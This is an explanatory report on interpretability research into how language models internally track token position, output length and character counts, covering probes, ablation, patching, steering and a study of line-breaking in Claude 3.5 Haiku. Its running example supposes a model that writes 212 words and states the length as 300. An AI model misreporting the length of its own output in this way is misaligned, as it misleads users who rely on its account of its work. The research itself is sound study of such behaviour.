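# Internal representations of output length and position in language models

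## What it means for a model to hold a count

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some activations vary regularly with quantities that the text doesn't state, such as how many characters a line already has or how much of an answer is still to come. Researchers call this pattern an internal representation of the quantity, and they have several methods for reading it.

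Models also produce statements about length, and these can be wrong. Suppose a user asks for a text of 300 words, and the model writes 212 words and adds a closing line that gives the length as 300. The requested length is 300, and so is the stated count, which is the number in the model's own answer. The true count, which a program obtains by counting the words, is 212. The decoded count, which researchers can read from the activations, is unknown until someone measures it.

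The stated count here equals the requested length, so the model could have produced its claim by copying a number from the instruction, with no counting at all. It is also possible that the activations carried a figure close to 212 while the output gave 300. Could the model not count, or did it have the count and output something else? The text of the reply is the same in both cases, which is why the question sends researchers to the activations. (Whether a decoded 212 would amount to *knowing* is a further problem, for a later section.)

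Shortfalls of this size are common. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures them as the output length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length, which gives (212 − 300)/300, or −29%, for the example. Of the 26 models tested, GPT-4o missed exact-length targets by 31% on average and o3-mini by 13%. Among newer models, the length statistics of *StoryScope* (2026), which cover more than 10,000 stories per model, show an average miss of 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5.4, though those stories had targets of several thousand words. Stated counts are also unreliable, at least in older models. In *Can I understand what I create?* (2024), GPT-4 scored an accuracy of 0.03 at counting all the words in paragraphs it had generated.

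A model that misses a word-count target may still be able to count. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked eleven models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models complied 49.5% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time when told "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Both instructions set the same counting task, so something besides counting ability caused the difference.

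Both answers have some support. Zhang and colleagues think a core bottleneck is that models can't recognise how many words they have generated. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller task, counting one letter in one word, and found the opposite pattern. When the model gave the wrong answer, the right number was often still readable inside it.

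### Tokens, words and characters

A model receives text as a sequence of identification numbers. A separate program cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens from the chunks of text that occur most often (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Roughly 30 to 40% of the entries are fragments. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) gives "somew" and "immedi" as examples. Vocabularies differ between models, so the same 212 words might come to 280 tokens in one model and 265 in another.

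Words are the easier of the two units to recover. Many vocabularies mark the tokens that begin a word, so a model could in principle count words by counting those tokens. It would still have to count by the same rule as the program that supplies the true count. Zhan and colleagues split the output at white space and leave headings and formatting in, so a lone dash between two spaces counts as a word. On a long text with many headings, two reasonable programs can disagree by several words.

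Characters are harder to count because a token's identification number contains no information about its spelling. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) states the standard view that the model does not have direct access to the characters in a token. Any information it has about a token's length or spelling comes from training. Barolo uses this to explain why models until recently failed to count the r's in "strawberry".

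Models' lack of a direct view of letters probably does not fully explain their errors in counting them. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports tests of eight models on 10,000 words. Errors increased with the number of letters in a word, and especially with the number of letters that occur more than once, but did not depend on word or token frequency. This suggests that the models have trouble with the counting itself. A model can also keep a good internal count without seeing characters directly. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, show that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of its tokens into a running count of characters, which it uses to decide where to break a line.

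### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes every token position through the same stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector then travels up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as two additions:

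h′ = h + Attention(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream that the layer receives. Because layers only add to this stream, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all later contributions, so researchers can ask which component supplied which part.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over only that position and earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mixture of the information they hold. The feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), transform the information at each position separately. A count of anything spread over many tokens therefore depends on attention to combine information from those tokens, and the MLPs can then transform the result.

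After the last layer, an output layer converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) stress in *PatchLens* that each run can use only the weights fixed in training and the text so far.

The model's design has no counter that goes up by one with each word. The model has to work out the count again from the text at every position, though attention lets it reuse some of what it computed at earlier positions. It produces the number in the example's closing claim the same way it produces any other token. Just before the number appears, the vector at that position has to favour "212" or "300". Attention can reach the "300" in the user's instruction directly, but no token in the text is "212".

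### Four quantities that a model might track

"Length" can mean several things. Suppose the instruction in the example is 40 tokens long, and the reply has five paragraphs and is 280 tokens long, including the special token that ends it. The table shows each kind of length at the 140th token of the reply.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value at the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | Place in the whole sequence, instruction included | 180 |
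| Length written so far | Tokens, words or characters since the reply (or the line) began | 140 tokens, about 106 words |
| Number of items | Complete units of some kind, such as list entries or paragraphs | 2 paragraphs |
| Remaining length | Tokens still to come before the response ends | 140 tokens |

Token position and length written so far differ only by the length of the instruction. If every instruction in an experiment is equally long, the results can't show which of the two the activations track. Counting items requires more than tracking position or length, because the model has to distinguish what belongs to the category from what doesn't.

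Remaining length depends on text the model has not yet written. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as r = T − t, where t is the current position in the response and T is the position of the token that ends it. Since the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, the same instruction yields replies of different lengths, so the activations can hold only an estimate of T. In the example, a reading of about 140 remaining tokens at the snapshot, halfway through the writing, would still mean that the activations already indicated a text far short of 300 words.

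### How a probe reads a number

The commonest instrument for reading a quantity is the linear probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the term to Alain and Bengio, who in 2017 trained simple classifiers on the intermediate layers of networks to see what each layer made available. For a count, the probe is a weighted sum:

ŷ = w · h + b

The vector h holds the activations at one position, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and ŷ is the decoded count.

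Training the probe does not change the model. Researchers run the model on many texts and store the activations. A program supplies the true count for each stored position, and an optimiser adjusts w and b until the weighted sums are close to the true counts, usually by minimising the squared error. The researchers then score the probe on texts not used in training. Merzouk and colleagues used 7,473 school mathematics problems for training and 1,319 others for scoring. Both steps require access to the activations, which outsiders have only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights, so most of the evidence on internal counts comes from such models, often small ones.

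Two scores are common. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, ignoring its direction. R² compares the probe with a lazy rival that gives the average true count every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of the rival's squared errors)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than the rival scores 0. Take four texts with these invented readings:

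| True count | Decoded count | Absolute error | Squared error | Rival's squared error (always 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 100 | 22,500 |
| 200 | 190 | 10 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 300 | 320 | 20 | 400 | 2,500 |
| 400 | 380 | 20 | 400 | 22,500 |

The absolute errors of the four predictions add up to 60, so the MAE is 15 words. The squared errors add up to 1,000, compared with 50,000 for always predicting the mean, so R² is 1 − 1,000/50,000 = 0.98.

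Neither score means much alone. Merzouk and colleagues illustrate their method with a toy answer of four tokens, whose remaining lengths are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their probe predicts 6, 3, 4 and 1, which gives an MAE of 1.0. This is far lower than 15, but R² over the four predictions is −0.6, because the true values barely vary and a constant guess of 2.5 would have had smaller squared errors. They instead compare the probe with two baselines. One predicts the median of the whole dataset at every position and has an MAE of 5.5. The other makes a single prediction before the answer begins and counts down from it (9, 8, 7, 6), which gives an MAE of 5.0.

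In the 300/212 example, the true and stated counts differ by 88 words. A probe with a typical error of 15 words could distinguish them, but one with a typical error of 90 words could not, even if its R² were good over a wide range of lengths.

A linear probe is useful for testing whether a model holds a count because the probe does little computation of its own. A program can work out the length of any text, and a sufficiently elaborate probe might likewise do the counting itself. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is *encoded in* a representation from one that is merely *computable from* it. If a plain weighted sum recovers the count, the model has already done most of the computation, and that is a reasonable working sense of "holding" a count. When a linear probe fails, the count may still be there in a curved or otherwise non-linear form, according to the survey on linear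 representations. A successful probe can also mislead by reading something that merely correlates with the count, a problem discussed in the section on comparing internal and stated counts.

### Logit lens, ablation, patching and steering

Decoding shows that information is present in the activations. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and observe the output.

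The logit lens is a decoding method. It applies the model's own output layer to the state at an intermediate layer to see which token would come out if the computation stopped there. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, Lincroft and colleagues show that the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. In the 300/212 example, the lens could show whether "212" ranks first at some middle layer before "300" replaces it. The lens needs no training, but it assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one, and often they do not.

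Ablation removes a component or a direction from the activations. To remove the direction w that a probe has found, researchers subtract from h the part that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Once the direction that the probe reads is removed, the probe gives the same reading for every text. If the model's stated counts also get worse, the direction contributed to them. If the stated counts don't change, Barez and colleagues warn that the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

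Patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. Datta and colleagues pair prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of a's in ada is", whose correct answers are 1 and 2. They save the activations from the "apple" run, copy one of them into the same place in the "ada" run, and measure how far the model's preference moves towards 1. A score of 0 means the copied activation made no difference, a score of 1 means it fully restored the preference from the "apple" run, and a negative score means it moved the preference in the opposite direction.

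Steering adds a chosen direction v, scaled by a strength α that the researcher sets, to the model's activations h as it generates text, giving h̃ = h + αv. If adding a "remaining length" direction makes replies longer, the direction can influence length. Merzouk and colleagues caution that this does not show that the model uses the direction when it is not being steered.

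## How a model tracks its position in the text

Token position is the simplest of the four quantities, but a token's identification number doesn't record it. The token "the" has the same number at the 5th position as at the 500th. Most developers therefore add position information explicitly. A model that generates text from left to right gets some position information from its attention even when developers add none.

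### Position encodings

Each attention layer computes three vectors at every position, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j gives a score for how much i draws from j. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output at i is the weighted sum of the values. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Without added information about position, the first layer would give the same weight to a word just before the query and the same word 200 tokens earlier.

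Position encodings change this. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) writes the absolute kind as a sum:

h_i = e(x_i) + p_i

Here e(x_i) is the vector for the token x_i, and p_i is the vector for position i. Some models, including GPT-3, learn the position vectors during training and store them in a table with one row per position, up to a fixed maximum. The original transformer computed them from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Either way, the residual stream contains the position before the first layer runs.

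Most open-weight models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. RoPE turns each query and each key by an angle proportional to its position, and the score then depends only on the distance between the two:

(R_i q) · (R_j k) = q · (R_{j−i} k)

RoPE rotates query and key vectors by an amount that depends on their position. If one pair of numbers in the vectors turns by 10° per position, a query at position 50 turns by 500° and a key at position 47 by 470°, a difference of 30°. At positions 1,050 and 1,047 the difference is also 30°, because the tokens are again three positions apart. RoPE doesn't write the position into the residual stream. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) points out that a model with this design should be able to distinguish identical tokens at positions 50 and 100 only by how each relates to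 the tokens around it. In practice, the attention patterns of such models also carry traces of absolute position.

### How causal attention supplies position

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that it never draws on later positions, so the 10th token has ten tokens to draw on and the 100th has a hundred. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that a single layer without any encoding can turn this difference into a position. Their construction needs one head:

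1. All keys are the same, so all scores are the same, and softmax gives each of the t available tokens a weight of 1/t.
2. The value is 1 at the special token that opens the text and 0 everywhere else.
3. The weighted sum is therefore 1/t.
4. The MLP that follows, if it is wide enough, converts 1/t into t.

The difference between the head's outputs at neighbouring positions is 1/t − 1/(t + 1) = 1/(t(t + 1)), or about 1/t², so it shrinks quickly as t grows. If the rest of the model's activity disturbs the output by a hypothetical 0.0001, the position computed from it will be wrong by about 0.0001 × t² tokens.

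| Position t | Signal 1/t | Gap to the next position | Error in the position, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.000099 | 1 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0000097 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000010 | 100 |

In the 300/212 example, the instruction takes 40 tokens and the reply takes 280, so the reply ends at position 320. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) argues that a model using a 1/t signal to distinguish neighbouring positions needs weights that grow rapidly as the text gets longer, which makes the signal weaker than an absolute encoding.

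The construction also needs a first token that differs from the others. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a model without positional encodings produces the same vector at every position if all the input tokens are identical, because the average of identical values is the same however many there are.

The proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. When they trained small models without position encodings, the attention patterns looked most like those of a model with a relative encoding, and least like those of models with absolute encodings or RoPE. The experiments in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) cast doubt on whether causal attention simulates a full encoding. Models with an encoding could learn that the important tokens were at the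 start or at the end of a sequence, but models with only causal attention could learn this only for the start.

### Evidence from models without encodings

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) provided the first systematic evidence in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters without positional encodings. The largest predicted text almost as well as a matching model with a learned position table, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10 compared with 13.05.

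They then trained a probe on each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. At the first layer the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers it could predict position, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as on the model with the table. Accuracy fell in the final layers. The probe was a two-layer network, so it could do some computation, but it received only one position's vector at a time and could not have counted the tokens.

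The predictions were accurate near the start of the text and less accurate further on. A 1/t signal would produce this pattern, but so would other signals that come from averaging over a growing number of tokens. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that causal attention lets the model estimate how many tokens precede each one. To test this, they trained a model that fills in blanks and attends in both directions, so that every position has the same tokens available. Its perplexity was 147 without a positional encoding and about 4 with one.

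Researchers tested whether the model uses position by shuffling the tokens before a randomly chosen one. The average prediction loss rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model depends on word order, but it is weaker evidence that the model keeps a running count, because a model that registered only which tokens were close together would also do badly on shuffled text.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, proposed a different signal, the similarity between attention outputs. Outputs at nearby positions resemble each other more than outputs far apart because they mix more of the same tokens. For example, the output at position 5 mixes the first five tokens, and the output at position 6 mixes the same five plus one more. In the simplest case, with even weights and token vectors at right angles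 to one another, the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) between the outputs at positions m and n is √(m/n), where m is the earlier position. Position 4 then has a similarity of 0.89 with position 5 and 0.82 with position 6. Position 100 has a similarity of 0.995 with position 101 and 0.990 with position 102, a much smaller difference, so this signal also fades as the text grows.

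Zuo and colleagues measured the pattern by computing how often the nearer of two earlier positions was also the more similar one. Random vectors score about 0.5. In small models trained on tasks such as reversing a string of digits, the score was 0.48 to 0.58 before the first layer and 0.80 to 0.95 after it. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.97 or more after the first layer, so causal attention produces the pattern even without training.

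In the untrained models, probes predicted position poorly from single vectors but well from the vectors' similarity to the last vector. The signal lies in the relation between two vectors, so a failed probe on single vectors doesn't rule out that the model has position information.

The models had about 10.6 million parameters in the standard setting and mostly read inputs of 9 to 22 tokens, far shorter than a 280-token reply. Zuo and colleagues think that neither their account nor an earlier one, based on how the spread of the numbers in each vector changes with position, fully explains how the models solve their tasks. In *Behind RoPE*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) later proved part of Zuo and colleagues' account. Even in a transformer with no learned weights, causal attention makes the second layer's attention scores higher for nearer tokens. They found a stronger version of this pattern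 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained without positional encodings.

### Position in more recent models

Most current models have positional encodings in at least some layers, and causal attention adds further positional information. Kim and colleagues found that causal attention distorts RoPE's purely relative pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. Ruscio and colleagues measured the effect in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They predicted attention scores from the distance between the two positions alone, then added the absolute positions and recorded how much R² improved. In Llama-3.2-3B, the improvement averaged 0.30 over the first five positions, 0.03 over positions 12 to 24, and 0.003 beyond position 200.

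They trace the effect to two sources. Softmax divides by a sum over all available tokens, which has more terms at later positions, and the residual stream accumulates position information. When they removed the causal restriction, 9% to 35% of the average effect remained, which they attribute to the residual stream. Part of this remainder comes from the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its vector is therefore the same in every text that opens with it, and later positions can use it as a fixed reference point.

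In Llama-3.2-1B, Ruscio and colleagues also removed the direction in the residual stream that best predicts absolute position. This reduced the effect by 3%, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. So a direction from which a probe reads position well may contribute little to how the model uses position in its attention. These figures describe only attention scores, and a probe might still decode position well at the 200th token.

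Some of the newest models have gone back to using attention layers without position encodings. According to *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 combines such layers, which cover the whole text, with gated linear attention layers, which favour recent tokens. This bias enters the residual stream, and the layers without encodings can get relative position from it.

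### Reading the number of generated tokens

In the 300/212 example, the model must track how far it has got in its own reply as well as its position in the text it reads. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, tested this by having models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families summarise news sentences. As each model generated its summary, they saved the activations at the nth generated token together with the number n. They then trained a small two-layer network to predict n from those activations.

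The prompts came in three versions. One asked only for a shorter sentence. Another said how many tokens to delete, and a third, called Priming, also gave the length of the original and the number of tokens to keep. For each version the researchers probed four places in a layer: the attention output, the residual stream after adding it, the MLP output, and the residual stream after adding that. These are the R² scores for Llama-3-8B with no length in the prompt:

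| Place in the layer | First layer | Second layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Residual stream after attention | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MLP output | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Residual stream after MLP | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The second layer's attention output predicted n best in nearly every model, with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.99. The main exception was Phi-3.5-mini with the Priming prompt, at 0.73. The first layer's residual stream probably scored only 0.20 because it still consists largely of the token's own vector, which has no information about n. Running the models at lower numerical precision changed the results little.

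A probe with an R² of 0.99 on short summaries may be less accurate on long replies. A probe's typical error is the standard deviation of the true counts times √(1 − R²). For token counts spread evenly from 1 to 280, as in the example's reply, the standard deviation is about 81 tokens, so the error would be about 8 tokens at an R² of 0.99 and about 18 at 0.95. Either would be small enough to detect a shortfall of 88 words. But Moon and colleagues trained their probes on single sentences. In one of their examples, the original has 22 words and the model's summary has 7. They also split their data at random and don't say whether they kept all tokens of a summary on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the scores may be somewhat too high.

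Researchers also looked for single units, meaning individual numbers in the activation vector, that carry the count. The second layer's attention output in Llama-2-13B-Chat has 5,120 units. The best single unit reached an R² of 0.11 when the prompt gave no length and 0.38 with the Priming prompt. All the units together reached 0.96 and 0.99, respectively, in the same model. The count is therefore spread over many units, with a few contributing more than the rest.

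To test whether the model uses these units, the researchers multiplied them by a constant at every generated token. With the Priming prompt, positive factors made summaries shorter and negative ones made them longer. In one example, the unmodified model wrote the 7-word summary "Armenian midfielder may miss match against Russia". Multiplying the ten strongest units by 10 shortened it to 6 words. Multiplying them by −5 lengthened it to 10 words, and by −10 to 19, nearly the whole original text. Multiplying the ten units that were worst at predicting n had no effect. The strongest units also affected length in translation and story writing.

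With the other two prompts, positive factors didn't shorten the summaries. In the study's newer models, which use grouped-query attention (a design in which several heads share keys and values), scaling controlled length only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on the task. A factor of −10 sometimes produced garbled summaries, such as "AssBlewUpNatGasPipEgy," so a change in length after such a large intervention could partly reflect damage to the model.

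### Length or position?

Moon and colleagues call what they found a length representation. In this report's terms, their probe reads the length written so far, in tokens. The number it predicts goes up by one with each token, whatever the summary's final length, whereas a plan to write nine tokens would stay at nine throughout. The R² was about as high when the prompt didn't mention a length as when it did.

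The probe is probably reading more than plain token position. Every prompt contained a different sentence, so the summaries began at different positions, and a probe that could read only the position in the whole sequence would have made errors as large as the differences in prompt length. However, the prompts all ended with the same words, and attention to those words could supply the distance from the start of the summary. Grammar could also provide a clue, because a one-sentence summary tends to open with its subject and close with a detail such as a place, so the kind of word gives a rough idea of how far along the summary is. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding filler to the prompts, or by having the model produce the same words at different points in a reply.

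The scaling experiment links some of the units to the end of the summary. If these units rise with n, multiplying them by 10 would make the activations look like those of a later token, and the model would stop sooner. This explanation fits the direction of the effect, but it remains a guess because an R² score doesn't show whether a unit rises or falls with n.

### From tokens to words

Even a perfect token count is not a word count. The number of tokens per word depends on the vocabulary and on the text, since rare names and technical terms break into more pieces. With two illustrative rates, the conversion looks like this:

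| Tokens per word | Tokens in 212 words | Words in 280 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 254 | 233 |
| 1.5 | 318 | 187 |

At 1.2 to 1.5 tokens per word, a reading of 280 tokens could mean anywhere from 187 to 233 words. The range is wider if the reply's starting point is unknown. Suppose a probe for token position gives 320 at the end of a reply that began somewhere between the 20th and 120th tokens. The reply is then 200 to 300 tokens long, or 133 to 250 words.

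In the 300/212 example, this still rules out the stated count, because 300 words at 1.2 tokens per word need 360 tokens and the whole sequence has only 320. It would not rule out a claim of 230 words. Long conversations make the problem harder, because signals such as 1/t barely differ between adjacent positions in a reply that begins at the 5,000th token.

Researchers can avoid most of the uncertainty in estimating a reply's word count from activations because they have the text, which shows where the reply began and how many tokens it uses per word. But the activations then supply only the number of tokens, and the researchers' program converts it to words. To represent a word count such as 212, the model would have to do the conversion itself.

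A model could in principle count words by dividing the output of one attention head by that of another. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the 280 tokens of a reply and has a value of 1 at each token that begins a word and 0 elsewhere. If the reply has 212 words, the head's output is 212/280, or about 0.76. A second head that spreads its attention the same way but has a value of 1 only at the first token outputs 1/280. Dividing the first output by the second gives 212. Moon and colleagues predicted counts of tokens rather than words, so their results don't show whether any model does this.

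## How a model counts characters and senses a limit

Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a study that Anthropic first published in October 2025. The study shows how a model that receives text as tokens can measure length in another unit. It is the most complete account so far of a model comparing a running count with a limit.

The model uses the count to break lines. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model that continues such a text has to produce a line break (a newline token) wherever the next word would run over the limit. Gurnee and colleagues' main example is a prompt whose third line is unfinished:

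| Line | Text | Characters | Characters with the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After gallium was ruled out due to melting point, | 49 | 53 |
| 2 | the engineers on the project chose the chemical | 47 | 55 |
| 3 | element with atomic number 13, also called | 42 | 51 |

The next word is "aluminum", which takes 9 characters with the space before it and would bring the line to 51. The limit is 50 characters, so the line should break, and the model gives the newline a probability of 0.79. In a companion prompt, the atomic number is 50, so the next word is "tin". That brings the line to only 46 characters, and no break is needed.

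The prompt never states the limit. Line 1 fitted at 49 characters and would have reached 53 with one more word, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. The model has to:

1. add up the lengths of the tokens in the current line (42 characters),
2. infer the width from the earlier lines (about 50),
3. compare the two (about 8 characters left),
4. set the remaining space against the length of the next word (9 characters, so it doesn't fit).

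Gurnee and colleagues chose this task because models do it well. They think the mechanism may be so clean because the task is common in training text. Texts that report their own word count are presumably much rarer, so the mechanism behind a claim like "300 words" may be messier.

### Adding up token lengths

The vector that the model looks up for each token reflects the token's length. When the researchers averaged these vectors for each token length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a rough circle in order of length.

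Attention heads in the first two layers then estimate how many characters have passed since the last newline. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to that newline and adds a small fixed estimate to the residual stream. Further along, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and adds a larger estimate. Both estimates assume an average token length of about 4 characters. One head in the first layer stays on the newline for about 4 tokens and then spreads over as many as 8, so its two estimates are roughly:

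4 × 4 = 16 characters, while it attends to the newline

(4 + 8) × 4 = 48 characters, once it no longer does

The head then adjusts the estimate up or down if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Alone, it does little more than separate the start of a line from the rest. Other heads switch at other points, so the sum of their outputs changes all along the line. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The second layer's heads also refine the first layer's estimate. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affects the count four times as much as the MLPs do.

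A linear probe on the residual stream after the second layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. The researchers also trained probes that treat each count from 1 to 150 as a separate category, and these had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. The two figures agree well, since an R² of 0.985 would correspond to an error of about 5.3 if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150.

An error of 5 characters matters in the example, where the model has 8 characters left and needs 9. The count becomes more precise over the next few layers, but the remaining error, together with the model's uncertainty about the limit and the next word, may help explain why it gives the newline a probability of 0.79 rather than closer to 1.

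### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores the character count along a curve rather than along one straight direction, which would be simpler. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens with that count, which gave them 150 points in a high-dimensional space. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation. The points form a single twisting curve in those six dimensions, and the curve looks like a coiled spring in the first three.

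Placing the counts along a straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a vector's direction matters more than its length. Moving along a straight line can turn a vector by at most 180°, which leaves an average of 1.2° between neighbouring counts. At the other extreme, each count could have its own dimension. That would take 150 dimensions, and the vector for 42 would be no more similar to the vector for 43 than to the vector for 140, so a small counting error would matter as much as a large one. A curve that winds through a few dimensions is long enough to keep the counts apart while still giving nearby counts similar vectors.

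As a side effect of the winding, the vector for 42 is similar to those for nearby counts, points away from those somewhat further off, and is slightly similar again to those further still. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing. They reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. Ringing therefore comes from fitting an ordered series into a few dimensions, not from anything specific to text.

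The researchers first found separate parts of the curve using a second network, called a crosscoder. They had trained it to describe Haiku's activations as combinations of 10 million possible directions, called features, only a few of which are active at any one time. Ten features responded to the character count, each over its own range. At the word "called" in the example, two were active, one that usually responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and one that responds to about 45 to 65. The relative strength of the two nearest features shows where the count lies between them. The researchers could reconstruct the whole curve closely using only these ten features.

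The features' ranges widen as the character count grows, so the representation is less precise later in a line. Crosscoders of different sizes found features with similar ranges, which suggests that the widening comes from the model rather than the method. Some features covering counts of about 20 to 45 also depend on more than the count, responding more strongly in wide lines or near the limit.

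No line in the study was longer than 150 characters, or about 25 words. The count restarts at every newline, so in the 300/212 example it could give the length of the current line but not of the whole reply.

### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the width at the newline tokens. At each newline it computes the length of the line that just ended, using a similar method but partly different heads. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines several line lengths into one limit. It might use the longest line, or give more weight to recent ones.

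The widths form a curve much like the one for the count, and certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the two. The query at the current token carries the count, and the key at the newline carries the width. In the residual stream the two curves are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The head's weights rotate the curves until the similarity is close to 1 and add an offset, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends most strongly to the newline when the line is almost full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

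A simplified version on a flat circle shows why the comparison needs more than one dimension. Suppose each character turns a vector by 2°, and a head is tuned to respond when 8 characters remain. The head turns the count vector by an extra 16°, and its score is the cosine of the remaining angle between the count and width vectors.

| Count | Width | Characters left | Angle between them after the turn | Score |
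|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 64° | 0.44 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | 0° | 1.00 |

The score depends only on the space left, so the same head works for any width. If the count and the width each lay on a straight line, the dot product could only multiply them. A line with 42 of its 50 characters filled would score 42 × 50 = 2,100, and one with 60 of 100 filled would score 60 × 100 = 6,000, even though the first has 8 characters left and the second has 40.

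A single boundary head can't precisely estimate how many characters remain. For example, one of Haiku's heads gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The model therefore uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. In one such set, the first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs distinguishes all of these values.

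### Setting the space against the next word

The model first estimates the remaining space without regard to which word comes next, then takes that word into account in later layers. In the example, a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching limit both feed a third feature, which makes the newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features have the opposite effect when a word will just fit.

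About 90% of the way through the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie along directions at right angles to each other. If i is the space left and j the length of the next word, including the space before it, the word fits when:

i − j ≥ 0

For "tin" the result is 8 − 4 = 4, so the word fits. For "aluminum" it is 8 − 9 = −1, so the line breaks. Because the two quantities have separate directions, a flat boundary can divide the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

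The researchers built such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a position where the line should break scored higher than one where it shouldn't 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors occur because the model mispredicts the next word. The study leaves open how the model handles words that span several tokens, or cases where several words of different lengths are likely.

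### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that contain the curve from one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline but changed little elsewhere.

They also replaced the true count with a false one. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, where the true count is 42, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count c:

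h̃ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this in three neighbouring early layers, and gave the word before "called" a matching false count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line. The text stayed the same, so the model was using the internal count. A similar substitution in the estimate of remaining space also shifted the newline prediction.

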